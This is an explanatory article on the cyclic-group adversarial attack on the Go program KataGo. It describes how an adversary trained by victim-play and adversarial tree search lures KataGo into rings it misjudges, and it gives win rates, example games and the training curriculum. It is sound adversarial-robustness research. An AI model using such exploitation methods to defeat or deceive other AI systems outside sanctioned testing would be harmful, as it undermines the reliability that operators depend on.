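# The cyclic-group attack on superhuman Go programs and how often it wins

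## What must a reader know about Go and KataGo to follow the attack?

Go is a two-player board game in which each side tries to hold more of the board than the other. Computer programs have beaten the best human players since the second half of the 2010s. KataGo, which David Wu first released in 2019, is the strongest such program that anyone can download and run, and many professionals use it to practise and analyse their games. In late 2022, researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The new program was weak enough to lose to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network at the time, which examined 4,096 positions before each move.

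*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how a program beat KataGo with the cyclic attack. The program lured KataGo into building a large group of stones that formed a ring, called a cyclic group, around some of the attacker's stones. It then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it whole. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, tested several ways of hardening Go programs against the attack, and a newly trained attacker defeated each defence.

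### Stones, liberties and capture

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections, or points, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Once placed, a stone stays where it is unless it is captured. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

Stones of one colour that are next to each other along a line form a connected group; diagonal contact does not count. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and all the stones in the group share them. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board, whatever its size. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture it on the next move.

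Two white stones side by side in the middle of an empty board have six liberties: two above, two below and one at each end. If Black occupies all of these except the right end, the white stones are in atari. If it is Black's turn, Black can play at the right end and remove both stones. If it is White's turn, White can play there instead, making a group of three with three liberties (above, below and to the right of the new stone), which is out of danger for the moment.

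A group can run away like this only while there is open board to run into. To be permanently safe, it needs two eyes. An eye is an empty point that the group completely encloses. One eye is not enough, because the opponent can fill every outside liberty first and then play into the eye, taking the last liberty and capturing the group. If the group has two separate eyes, a stone that the opponent plays into either one has no liberties, and the group still has the other eye, so the stone dies and the group survives. Go players call such a group alive. A group that cannot make two eyes, and cannot connect to a group that has them, is dead unless it can first capture some of the stones around it. When two groups without eyes enclose one another, the result usually depends on a race to capture, and the side that runs out of liberties first loses its stones. A competent amateur can work out who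 will win by counting liberties.

The ko rule stops a player from immediately recapturing a single stone if that would restore the previous position, and the stricter superko rule forbids returning to any earlier position.

The attack games used area scoring, in which each player gets one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround at the end. White, who moves second, gets a bonus called komi, which Wang and colleagues set at 6.5 points. The board has 361 intersections, so Black needs 184 to win, because White then has 177 plus 6.5, or 183.5. When a group is captured, the intersections it occupied stop counting for its owner and normally count for the opponent instead. Losing a ring of 40 stones therefore shifts the margin by about 80 points, which is more than most leads.

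Human players stop when the outcome is clear, agree on which stones are dead, and remove them before counting, but programs in a computer match don't make such agreements. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a compact rule set for computer Go, in which stones are removed before the count only if they lie inside areas surrounded by the opponent's pass-alive groups. A group is pass-alive if the other side could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. KataGo was trained under these rules at least as often as under any alternative, so unfamiliar rules do not explain its losses.

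### What KataGo's network computes

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). It had some help from hand-made input features that mark Go-specific facts about the position. The first main training run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Since November 2020, volunteers have lent their own machines to a much longer run.

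KataGo is built around a neural network that takes in a board position, the recent moves and the rules in force. Two of its outputs matter here. The policy output assigns a probability to every possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance that the player to move will win. KataGo trains both on games it plays against itself. On some turns of each game, it runs a long search (described below) and records the result. Training then pushes the policy output towards the moves the search favoured, and the value output towards the actual winner of the game. A search usually improves on the network's first guess, so the next network starts from better guesses, its searches improve in turn, and the cycle repeats.

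Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and the eventual owner of each point on the board. These extra targets speed up learning. Errors in predicted ownership show which parts of the board the network misjudged, which the win or loss alone barely reveals.

The name of a KataGo network gives its size and the amount of training it has had. The original target of the attack was b40c256-s11840935168, from June 2022, which Wang and colleagues call Latest and Tseng and colleagues call base-victim. The "b40" means 40 residual blocks, the layers of computation that a position passes through in sequence. The "c256" means 256 channels, the number of values that the network keeps for each point of the board at each stage. The "s" gives the number of training steps, here about 11.8 billion, counted in positions shown to the network. A longer form of the name adds "d2898845681", for the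 2.9 billion rows of game data used in training, so each row was used about four times on average.

Wang and colleagues estimate that training that network took at least 15,881 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of computing on a single Nvidia V100 graphics processor. They scaled up the documented 6,730 GPU-days of an earlier run by the amount of data, assuming that each row of later data took at least as much computing to produce.

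The KataGo engine has since reached version 1.18, and its public training run switched in August 2026 to transformers, a different network design. In mid-November 2026, the run's strongest confidently rated network was kata1-tf3-b11c768-s12382M-d6533M, whose name can be read the same way.

### Search and visits

KataGo can play directly from its network's policy output without looking ahead, which is called playing with the raw network. Normally it looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round of the search, called a playout, starts at the current position and chooses moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The search adds that position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the running averages of all the positions along the path.

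The choice at each step follows a formula. Among the available moves *m*, the search takes the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(m) = Q(m) + k \cdot p(m) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{T}}{1 + n(m)}$$

*Q(m)* is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through move *m*, and *p(m)* is the probability that the policy output gave the move. *n(m)* is the number of playouts that have gone through it, and *T* is the total of those counts over all available moves. The constant *k* was 1.1 in Wu's paper. The formula adds an exploration term to the move's average value, which draws the search to moves that have turned out well. The exploration term is largest for moves with a high policy probability and few playouts, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. The search applies the same rule from the opponent's side on the opponent's turns, so it models the opponent as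 choosing the kind of replies KataGo would play.

When the search budget runs out, the program picks its move at random, giving a higher probability to candidates that received more playouts.

Through the factor *p(m)*, the network's policy output determines where the search looks. Suppose only one move saves the game and the policy output gives it a probability of 0.1%. Until the search tries that move, the move has no average of its own, so Wu's program uses the average of the position it is played from, minus a penalty of up to 0.2. If all the moves already tried look equally good, the search won't try this one until the exploration term outweighs the penalty. With Wu's constants, that takes about 35,000 playouts through that position, compared with about 500 if the move's probability is 1%. More search therefore helps, but slowly, where the network is confidently wrong. Even after the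 search tries the right move, the value output still has to evaluate it correctly.

Search is normally measured in visits, the number of positions the search examines before each move. With one visit, KataGo plays using the raw network alone. During the volunteer run, KataGo used 1,500 visits for the self-play turns it recorded for training, which gives a rough idea of an ordinary budget. A win rate against KataGo means very little without the number of visits, because the same network differs greatly in strength between 1 visit and 500.

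### How strong the June 2022 network is

Wang and colleagues estimated the network's strength on the Elo scale of goratings.org, a site that ranks professional players. On an Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about ten games for every loss. The top human player was rated 3845 at the time.

| Search budget | Estimated Elo | Comparison with human players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 visit (raw network) | about 2738 | weak professional |
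| 8 visits | about 3063 | within the world's top 500 |
| 128 visits | no figure | superhuman beyond this point |
| 512 visits | about 4500 | more than 600 points above the top human |

These numbers come from a chain of comparisons, not from games between the June 2022 network and professionals. ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals while searching 80,000 positions a move. Wang and colleagues assume that a program with this record would win at least 90% of games against the best human, which puts it at 4245 or higher. A later version of ELF was about 150 points stronger, which puts it at 4395. The best network in Wu's 2019 paper was about level with that version when both had 1,600 visits, and the estimate relies on the assumption that they would stay level at 80,000. The raw June 2022 network won 27 of 3,200 games against roughly that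 2019 network at 1,600 visits, a gap of about 823 points. Extrapolating the older network from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds another 834 points to the gap. Subtracting both from 4395 gives 2738 for the raw network. The figures for 8 and 512 visits add 325 and 1,762 points, the gains from search in games between KataGo networks.

Wang and colleagues point out that a record of 20 wins in 20 games is statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%. Using 83% instead of 90% would lower every figure in the table by about 120 points, but the network at 512 visits would still be more than 500 points above the top human. Even allowing for reasonable doubt about the win rate, the network seems to be superhuman with a moderate search, though the exact visit count at which it becomes superhuman is uncertain.

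According to the project's site, ratings of this kind may be somewhat too high because they are based only on games between KataGo networks.

Elo ratings assume that playing strength is transitive. If A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C by a margin that the ratings predict. Any strength estimate that compares players through a series of shared opponents relies on this assumption at every step. Transitivity fails when an opponent trains against one particular program. The attacking program beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat. KataGo's rating therefore describes its play against ordinary opponents and doesn't predict how it will do against one trained to beat it.

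A second line of evidence for the raw network's strength comes from KGS, an online Go server, where three bots running a slightly older network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th among players from roughly the top 80 in Europe. Online rankings are soft evidence because people concentrate less than in tournaments, some may cheat with an AI, and anyone can play a bot repeatedly until they learn its habits. Wang and colleagues also describe the raw network inconsistently, as "competitive with top professionals", as comparable to a top-100 European player, and, in the detailed appendix, as a weak professional. "Weak professional" fits their own estimate, which puts the network 1,100 points below the world's best. "Competitive with top professionals" does not, since a player that far behind would expect to win about one game in 600.

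A July 2026 match compares KataGo more directly with the top human, though it used a much later version of the program. Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, won 2–1, which is a fine result for a human. But he needed a large head start, a two-stone handicap that let him begin with two stones on the board. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that in the deciding game Shin had five hours and KataGo had 20 seconds a move, and that the handicap gave him an opening lead of 18.5 points and he won by 11.5. He won by avoiding fights and playing for territory, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026).

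### What the attacker may do

Both papers use the same threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacking program, or adversary, plays against KataGo, the victim, as an ordinary player. It can place stones on legal points or pass, but it cannot alter the board in any other way or interfere with KataGo's computations.

The adversary's only privilege is what Wang and colleagues call gray-box access. It can feed any position to the victim's network and read the outputs. It uses these outputs in its own search to predict the victim's replies, a method called adversarial tree search. It cannot read the network's weights, the learned numbers inside it, even though KataGo publishes them.

 

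The attacker can run the program but can't see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a commercial program has the same access, so the result applies more widely than it would if the attack required the weights.

The victim does not learn from one game to the next, so a line of play that beats it once can keep beating it. A person who had lost two large rings this way would presumably start watching for the attack.

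Wang and colleagues had to show that their adversary didn't beat KataGo simply by being better at Go, as a program might if it trained for longer or searched more deeply. They therefore tracked how much computation the adversary used as well as its win rate, and looked for a cycle of results in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats an ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. KataGo had to have some weakness, because perfect play is out of reach in a game with about 10^172 possible positions. It was much less certain that anyone could find one with a reasonable amount of computation, since self-play should already have exposed the mistakes that are easy to exploit.

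## How does the trap unfold on the board?

The adversary places a few stones as bait, and KataGo surrounds them, forming a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside until KataGo can no longer defend it, while KataGo misses moves that would obviously save it. Meanwhile, the adversary has to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

### Bait, ring and encirclement

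The ring is in danger because the bait occupies the space where the ring would otherwise form eyes. Suppose 12 black stones form a ring around a two-by-two space, with white stones on three of the four points inside. If the board around it is empty, the ring has 17 liberties, one inside and 16 outside. White has to fill the 16 outside points first, because a fourth white stone inside would take away the last liberty of White's own stones. White's 17th move, on the inside point, then captures the ring. At any time before that, Black can play on the same point and capture the three white stones in a single move, which opens up space inside the ring.

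Real rings are bigger and less tidy, but the same defence usually works. Tseng and colleagues looked at cyclic attacks on later, hardened programs and found that a human could capture the inside group before losing the ring, since the inside stones have few liberties and cannot gain more. They believe an amateur would defend correctly "virtually 100% of the time". This is an expert's judgement, not a measured rate, but the adversary's losses to amateurs are consistent with it. A ring can also survive by connecting to a friendly group outside, capturing some of the stones around it, or making two eyes.

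The encirclement can be loose. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a step-by-step guide to the attack for strong amateurs, advises that the surrounding stones don't need eyes as long as the ring cannot break out. The attacker can even start the encirclement from stones that look dead, deep in territory that KataGo controls. Next, the attacker starts filling the ring's liberties, even if a count suggests that the ring will win the race. KataGo tends to play elsewhere, which gives the attacker a free move each time. It often chooses the small, slack moves that Go programs make when they are far ahead.

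The capture has to be worth more than the attacker gave up to get it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who co-wrote both papers, once captured the ring in a game against a KataGo-based bot and still lost on points, according to *Human games*, a page on the research project's website. The adversary rarely has this problem. Another page, *Cyclic attack*, shows 20 of its wins against the June 2022 network, which played with settings ranging from no search to 10 million visits a move. The adversary won 18 of them by more than 100 points. In one game at 4,096 visits, it captured 56 stones and lost three. The page also shows four games the adversary lost, by between 127.5 and 282.5 points. These games are a showcase and may not be representative, but the margins make sense because the adversary lets KataGo build a huge lead in exchange for one capture, and loses heavily if the capture fails.

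### One game from start to finish

In Wang and colleagues' paper, Pelrine, a 6-dan player, analyses one game in detail. *Game analysis*, also on the project's website, gives the settings. KataGo played Black, using the June 2022 network with 1,600 visits a move. The researchers had allowed it to pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside its own secure territory, to block an unrelated trick that wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary played White with 600 visits a move, using a version saved after 498 million of its 545 million training steps.

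White opened badly. By move 9, KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine agrees that Black would have had a large advantage in a high-level game between humans.

At move 20, White began forming a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. These stones were dead by ordinary standards, and the adversary consistently uses such a group as bait. Elsewhere White played low, mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this made the later encirclement easier. KataGo, playing Black, was so strong in the centre that it could leave several white moves there unanswered, and White needed unanswered moves to complete the encirclement.

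A later attacker similarly tended to build long groups on the second line. The commentary in *Iterated adversarial training* suggests that these groups leave KataGo plenty of room for the ring. They also create many small, profitable moves near the edge, which may draw KataGo's search away at critical moments. According to the commentary, it is unclear whether any of this makes a decisive difference.

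At move 74, White started using its four "dead" stones as part of an encirclement, which took more than 100 moves to complete. Meanwhile, Black's stones in the top left became an isolated group that connected back to itself in a loop. Such groups rarely occur in human games, as *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* points out, but the adversary can produce them reliably. The loop may not have to be complete. Wang and colleagues cite the position at move 189 as an example of KataGo misjudging a loop with one stone missing.

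Move 189 was also Black's last chance to save the ring. A move at the point marked "A" in the published diagram would have done so and left Black winning by a huge margin, but KataGo played elsewhere. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a saving move. The commentary attributes move 189 to White in one place, but Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so the mistake was KataGo's.

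The game continued for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points. Under area scoring, White had 219 points on the board plus 6.5 komi, and Black had 142. Since Black would have won easily with the ring intact, losing the ring must have shifted the score by far more than 83.5 points.

### KataGo's estimate of its own chances

In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then it is usually too late to save the ring. The project's home page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes KataGo as still confident "many moves after it has irreversibly lost".

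Wang and colleagues measured how wrong these estimates were, using a standard score called binary cross-entropy. If KataGo gave probability *q* to the result that actually occurred, the error is

$$\text{error} = -\ln q$$

A player that gives itself a 50% chance of winning scores 0.69 whether it wins or loses, while one that is 99% sure of winning scores 0.01 after a win and 4.6 after a loss, so confident mistakes add heavily to the error. The researchers calculated this error throughout games in which the June 2022 network had 4,096 visits. They averaged it separately for games the adversary won and games KataGo won, and used KataGo's games against itself as a baseline.

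In the games the adversary won, the error stayed above the baseline for most of the game and came close to it only 40 to 50 moves before the end. The games continue long after the ring is captured, so this timing is consistent with a warning only one move before the capture. Looking only at games that KataGo lost would normally exaggerate its overconfidence, because all its optimistic estimates in those games turn out to be wrong. Here the effect should be small, since the adversary won about 97% of its games at this search budget.

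KataGo's estimate does not always collapse just once. In a randomly selected game, KataGo played White with 4,096 visits against the fully trained adversary. During a ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone and make threats elsewhere in between, its estimate swung back and forth:

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
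| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

KataGo's search found a losing line at move 250, but at move 254 it again estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The adversary captured the group at move 273, and KataGo's estimate stayed below 1% until the game ended at move 347. Some of the swings may reflect real changes in the position, since a ko fight can reverse who is ahead. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less extreme, although it is by far the weaker player.

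### How far ahead KataGo would have to look

Wang and colleagues describe how well hidden a trap is by its moves-to-capture, the number of moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of its group. In the annotated game, the count starts at move 189. If White had captured the ring at move 196, for example, the moves-to-capture would be seven. The 109 moves after move 189 run to the end of the game, not to the capture.

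A strong player has to do the counting because it requires finding the last position from which KataGo could still have won with perfect play. The player counts as if the adversary captures as quickly as it can, but includes any delaying moves that KataGo played. A higher count makes the trap harder for a search to detect because the capture appears only after a longer line of play.

The researchers compared two random samples of 25 games each that the adversary won. The average was 6.36 moves (standard deviation 2.87) when KataGo had 1,600 visits and faced the 498-million-step adversary, and 8.36 moves (standard deviation 2.69) when KataGo had 10 million visits and faced the fully trained adversary. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time if the true averages were equal. Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversary probably learned to set deeper traps when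 it trained against opponents that searched more.

Another possible explanation is that deep search catches the shallow traps, so only the deeper ones appear among the adversary's wins. Wang and colleagues think this effect cannot be large, because the adversary still won about three-quarters of its games against the 10-million-visit opponent. But shallow traps could have failed in the remaining quarter, and six of the 25 games in the 1,600-visit sample had traps of only three moves, while the other sample had none shorter than five. Without those six games, the 1,600-visit average would be 7.42, which would close about half of the gap. The adversary may well have learned to set deeper traps, but this comparison is weaker evidence of that than the p-value suggests.

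### Games the adversary lost

Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In all ten, KataGo had formed a ring or a ring with one stone missing. The adversary had lured KataGo into this shape and failed only at capturing the stones.

In four of the ten games, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately, or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo save the group. Some of these mistakes happened because the adversary's search predicts KataGo's replies from the raw policy output, as if KataGo did not look ahead. If the raw network would leave the ring undefended, capturing does not appear urgent, so the adversary plays elsewhere. KataGo then searches and finds the defence. When the researchers had the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well, it chose the right move in these cases. They suspect that the adversary's generally poor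 play also contributed, and that its own network may misjudge rings.

In the other six games, the adversary never had a clear chance to capture. KataGo broke the encirclement by taking some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another of its groups. It may have detected the threat, but any player with a big lead might make most of these moves to tidy up the position. A win for KataGo is therefore poor evidence that it evaluated the ring correctly.

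The adversary also wasted winning positions against much deeper search. It lost nine of 50 games against the June 2022 network at one million visits. In five of those losses, it had trapped a ring and would have won with perfect play, but it made a mistake that let the ring escape. The researchers returned to the last winning position in each of these five games and had the adversary simulate KataGo's search at different depths. It found the correct move in two positions with 10 simulated visits, three with 100, four with 10,000, and all five with 100,000. Winning those games would have raised its record from 41 wins to 46, so its win rate at one million visits somewhat understates how often KataGo falls into the trap.

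### Smaller boards

The attack needs a fairly large board. The original adversary trained on every size from 7×7 to 19×19, and Wang and colleagues tested it on each size against the June 2022 network with 8,192 visits. It built rings and won only on boards of 12×12 and larger.

The smallest board on which the cyclic attack works varies between attackers. Tseng and colleagues tested later attackers against hardened KataGo networks with 512 visits. One cyclic attacker began winning with its usual method at 11×11, and another only at 15×15. Some later attackers also won games on 7×7 and 8×8 boards, but these looked like ordinary games that Black won, probably because the komi favoured Black.

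The 12-stone ring described earlier and the stones needed to surround it fit into a six-by-six area, so a lack of space for the ring cannot fully explain the limit. But the attacker also needs room to give KataGo a large centre while keeping enough territory elsewhere. Tseng and colleagues add that small boards allow far fewer possible games, which makes defence easier. They also concede that more training on small boards might have uncovered an attack there. The original adversary played only 11% of its training games on boards smaller than 12×12, so KataGo may have the same weakness on boards smaller than those where this adversary could exploit it.

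## How was the attack found and trained?

Wang and colleagues discovered the cyclic attack by training a program to beat KataGo with any legal moves. They did not know about the weakness until the program exploited it. The program learned much as KataGo does, with two main changes. It played against KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

### Victim-play

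In KataGo's ordinary training, one network plays both sides and learns from both sides' moves. In victim-play, the adversary plays a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns. If it also learned from KataGo's moves, it would start to imitate the program it was supposed to beat. Because the frozen copy never adapts, a move it answers badly is a good move for the adversary, even if that move would be poor against other opponents.

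Adam Gleave, one of the paper's lead authors, helped develop this kind of attack in 2020 against simulated humanoid robots that performed below human level. The work on KataGo combined the attack with tree search and the self-play training method of DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which KataGo also follows.

Wang and colleagues started the adversary's network from random weights because the threat model ruled out copying KataGo's weights and because they wanted the adversary to explore. Random weights have no bias against strange strategies, whereas training a network that already plays sensible Go may only make it better at sensible Go.

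A random network, however, loses practically every game against a strong opponent, and those losses give little information about which moves were better than others. KataGo's extra training targets, such as the owner of each point, helped because the network could learn which parts of the board it held even from a lost game. The researchers also started the adversary against much weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

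### Searching for moves that KataGo answers badly

An ordinary tree search models the opponent as a copy of itself that looks for the best reply. This suits self-play, but a program that can win only if KataGo blunders needs a search that accounts for those blunders. Wang and colleagues call their version adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS.

On the adversary's turns, each playout picks the move with the highest score, as usual. On the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network on the position and picks a reply at random, weighted by the probabilities in the network's policy output.

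The search's running totals leave out most positions in which the victim is to move. Each position *x* in the tree has a weight:

$$
w(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the adversary is to move, or the game is over} \\ 0 & \text{if the victim is to move and the game is not over} \end{cases}
$$

For a candidate move *m*, let *D(m)* be the set of positions in the tree that follow from it, including the one it leads to directly. If *v(x)* is the estimated value of position *x* for the adversary, the weighted count and the weighted average are

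$$
n_A(m) = \sum_{x \in D(m)} w(x), \qquad Q_A(m) = \frac{1}{n_A(m)} \sum_{x \in D(m)} w(x)\, v(x)
$$

On its own turns, the adversary then uses KataGo's usual formula with these two quantities in place of the ordinary ones:

$$
\text{score}(m) = Q_A(m) + k \cdot p(m) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{T_A}}{1 + n_A(m)}
$$

Here *p(m)* is the probability from the adversary's own policy output, *T_A* is the sum of the weighted counts over all available moves, and *k* again sets how much the search explores. For a move it has not yet tried, the search falls back on an estimate based on the parent position, as KataGo does. When the budget runs out, the adversary plays move *m* with a probability proportional to

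$$
n_A(m)^{1/\tau}
$$

where the temperature *τ* controls how strongly it favours the moves with the highest counts.

The zero weight probably keeps KataGo's misjudgements out of the averages. According to Tseng and colleagues, about half of the adversary's 600 visits per move call the victim's network. That network rates a doomed ring as safe, so its evaluations would make a good trap look like a bad move. The adversary's own network would not evaluate these positions any better, because it trains only on positions where the adversary is to move.

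To see what the change does, suppose the adversary has two possible moves. The first sets a trap that wins if the victim ignores it and loses if the victim defends. The victim's network gives the defence a probability of 10%. The second is a solid move that wins 20% of the time, whatever the victim does. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

Ordinary search assumes the best reply. Once it has tried the defence and seen that the trap fails, it sends more and more playouts down that line, and the trap's value sinks towards 0. It therefore chooses the solid move, worth 0.2. In adversarial search, the victim ignores the trap in about 90 of every 100 playouts and defends in about 10, so the trap is worth

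$$
0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9
$$

and the adversary plays it. Against a perfect opponent this would be a mistake. Against a victim that plays straight from its policy output, 0.9 is exactly right.

Adversarial search as described so far is too optimistic against a victim that searches. If the victim's search finds the defence half the time, the trap is worth 0.5, and if it finds the defence nine times in ten, the trap is worth 0.1 and the solid move is better. Adversarial search would still value the trap at 0.9 in both cases.

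### More accurate predictions and what they cost

Wang and colleagues tested three variants of the search, which differ only in how they predict the victim's reply.

| Variant | How it predicts a reply | Network evaluations per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling (A-MCTS-S) | draws from the victim's policy output | 1 |
| Symmetry-averaging (A-MCTS-S++) | draws from the policy output averaged over rotated and mirrored boards | up to 8 |
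| Recursive (A-MCTS-R) | runs a new search on the victim's behalf | as many as the simulated victim has visits |

A Go board has eight equivalent orientations, and KataGo's network produces slightly different outputs for each. KataGo averages over several orientations when it plays without search and at the starting position of every search. The second variant imitates this averaging, but it did not do measurably better than plain sampling against the June 2022 network with 4,096 visits. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of its own did not help either.

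The recursive variant is the only one that accounts for the victim's search. When it uses the victim's settings, it models the victim perfectly except for the randomness in KataGo's choice of moves. But it multiplies the adversary's computation by roughly the victim's search budget, which makes it impractical against a victim with thousands of visits. The researchers therefore trained the adversary with the sampling variant, even in the later stages when the victim was searching deeply.

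This worked better than the example might suggest, probably because the adversary's network learns from the results of actual games. If KataGo keeps using search to escape a certain kind of trap, the network learns to assign lower values to the positions leading up to it, even though the adversary's search still predicts the wrong reply.

Simulating the victim's search with far fewer visits can also help. In the five positions described earlier, where the adversary had let a trapped ring escape, 100 simulated visits corrected three of the mistakes. Wang and colleagues estimate that this adds 600 × 100 = 60,000 visits per move, or about 30,000 if only half of the adversary's visits need a prediction. Both figures are far below the victim's million visits.

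The researchers chose positions in which the sampling variant had already failed, so the recursive variant could only improve on it there. Full games are a fairer test. They ran 48-game matches between the June 2022 network, using 8,192 visits, and a weaker version of the adversary, saved after 503 million training steps and using 128 visits. The adversary's win rate tended to rise with the depth of the simulated search, though not with every increase, and 48 games are too few to measure the gain precisely.

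### From a passing trick to the ring

The first adversary, trained for about 20 GPU-days, won by inducing KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked this with the hard-coded limit on passing described earlier, which also stops KataGo from filling its own secure territory while it waits to pass. They then trained a second adversary from scratch against the protected program, and it found the cyclic-group attack.

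The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, by about 30 Elo points. The protected version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unprotected one when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both had 2,048 visits.

The protection created a new weakness in a kind of standoff called seki, where two opposing groups share their last liberties and whichever side plays there first loses its stones. The right decision is to leave the area alone and pass once nothing else remains to play. The protected KataGo cannot pass, so it plays into the standoff and loses the group. In one published position, the ordinary June 2022 network passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the protected version loses by 25.5.

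The researchers discovered this when they trained another adversary that started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. It set up one seki after another against the protected program, but it lost to KataGo without the rule. The adversary that started from random weights beat the unprotected program, which confirms that it found a weakness in KataGo itself. This fits the argument that a random start encourages exploration, but with only one run of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

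Wang and colleagues also wrote four much simpler attacks by hand: playing random moves, playing random moves as near the edge as possible, spiralling inwards from the edge, and mirroring the opponent's moves. The edge attack won 45% of its games as White against the unprotected June 2022 network without search, mostly because of komi. None of the four worked well once that network had even four visits, and none worked well against the protected version at any setting.

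### Twenty-eight opponents

The adversary that found the ring trained against a curriculum, a sequence of 28 opponents that all used the passing rule. It moved to the next opponent each time its win rate exceeded a threshold.

| Step | Opponent | Visits | Win rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Checkpoints 39, 49 and 63 (6 blocks) | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | Checkpoint 79 (10 blocks) | 1 | 50% |
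| 5 | Checkpoint 99 (15 blocks) | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | Checkpoint 127 (20 blocks) | 1 | 50% |
| 7–10 | Checkpoints 200, 300, 400 and 469 (40 blocks) | 1 | 50% |
| 11 | June 2022 network (40 blocks) | 1 | 50% |
| 12–21 | June 2022 network | 2, doubling to 1,024 | 75% |
| 22–24 | June 2022 network | 1,600, then 4,096, then 8,192 | 75% |
| 25–27 | June 2022 network | 16,384, doubling to 65,536 | 75% |
| 28 | June 2022 network | 131,072 | last step |

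A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training, and KataGo's developers publish theirs. Checkpoint 39 had trained for about 45 million steps, compared with 11.8 billion for the June 2022 network. It was also the same size as the adversary, with 6 blocks and 96 channels. The opponent's network improves over the first 11 stages of the adversary's training, and after that only its search improves.

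A higher threshold keeps the adversary training longer against opponents whose games take little compute to generate. Tseng and colleagues used the same reasoning when they trained later adversaries, raising the threshold to 90% for opponents with about 512 visits or more.

The adversary had to find new weaknesses as its opponents in the curriculum got stronger. What it learned early on against checkpoint 39, the weakest opponent, did not work well against the later networks. The attack that eventually worked on the June 2022 network also worked on checkpoint 127, but it did poorly against checkpoint 39.

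### What the adversary learned, and when

To follow these changes, the team's Go expert studied games from roughly every tenth of the training run. At each stage, the expert reviewed five randomly chosen games against each of four protected opponents: checkpoints 39 and 127 and the June 2022 network, all without search, and the June 2022 network with 4,096 visits. These games, about 200 in total, were enough to identify the main phases but not their exact timing.

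At first the adversary quickly became good at beating checkpoint 39 and improved only slowly against the others. The expert found no consistent plan in these games. The adversary won by capturing stones its opponent had misjudged, usually only a few moves after the opponent's last chance to save them. KataGo's early networks therefore seem to have had trouble counting liberties in many kinds of positions.

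By about 220 million training steps, the adversary was consistently beating both checkpoint 127 and the June 2022 network without search, and it had developed a recognisable method. It got the victim to build one large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with ko fights and single stones in atari. The victim often filled one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, and the adversary then captured everything. In the published example, Black could have given up a few stones at the bottom of the board to save the rest, but connected them and lost the whole right side.

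At this stage, the group that the attack targeted was sometimes a ring but more often was not. Tseng and colleagues likewise classify the first version that could beat the June 2022 network without search, saved at 227 million steps, as non-cyclic. The method won almost no games against a victim using 4,096 visits, because the victim could usually save its group until just before it was captured, and even a moderate search looks far enough ahead to see the capture in time.

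Meanwhile, the adversary's results against checkpoint 39 got worse. This older network often makes unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do. The new method left dozens of stones for it to capture, and some of those captures happened to save the large group. The expert doubts that checkpoint 39 detected the danger, and the network still lost a fair number of games.

From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly built rings. The ring seems to refine the earlier method, since both depend on a large group that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. It was very effective against the June 2022 network without search, but for more than 200 million further steps the adversary still did poorly when that network searched, because its traps were too shallow. Successful attacks on a victim with 4,096 visits needed a moves-to-capture of at least three. Many of the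 adversary's traps fell short of that, partly because it still scattered kos and stones in atari around the board, as it had in the earlier method.

As training approached 500 million steps, the attacking program began to build rings with deeper traps and to win consistently against opponents that searched more. The version saved at 498 million steps had trained against opponents using at most 256 visits. Over the last 47 million steps, that maximum rose to 131,072.

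### What the training cost

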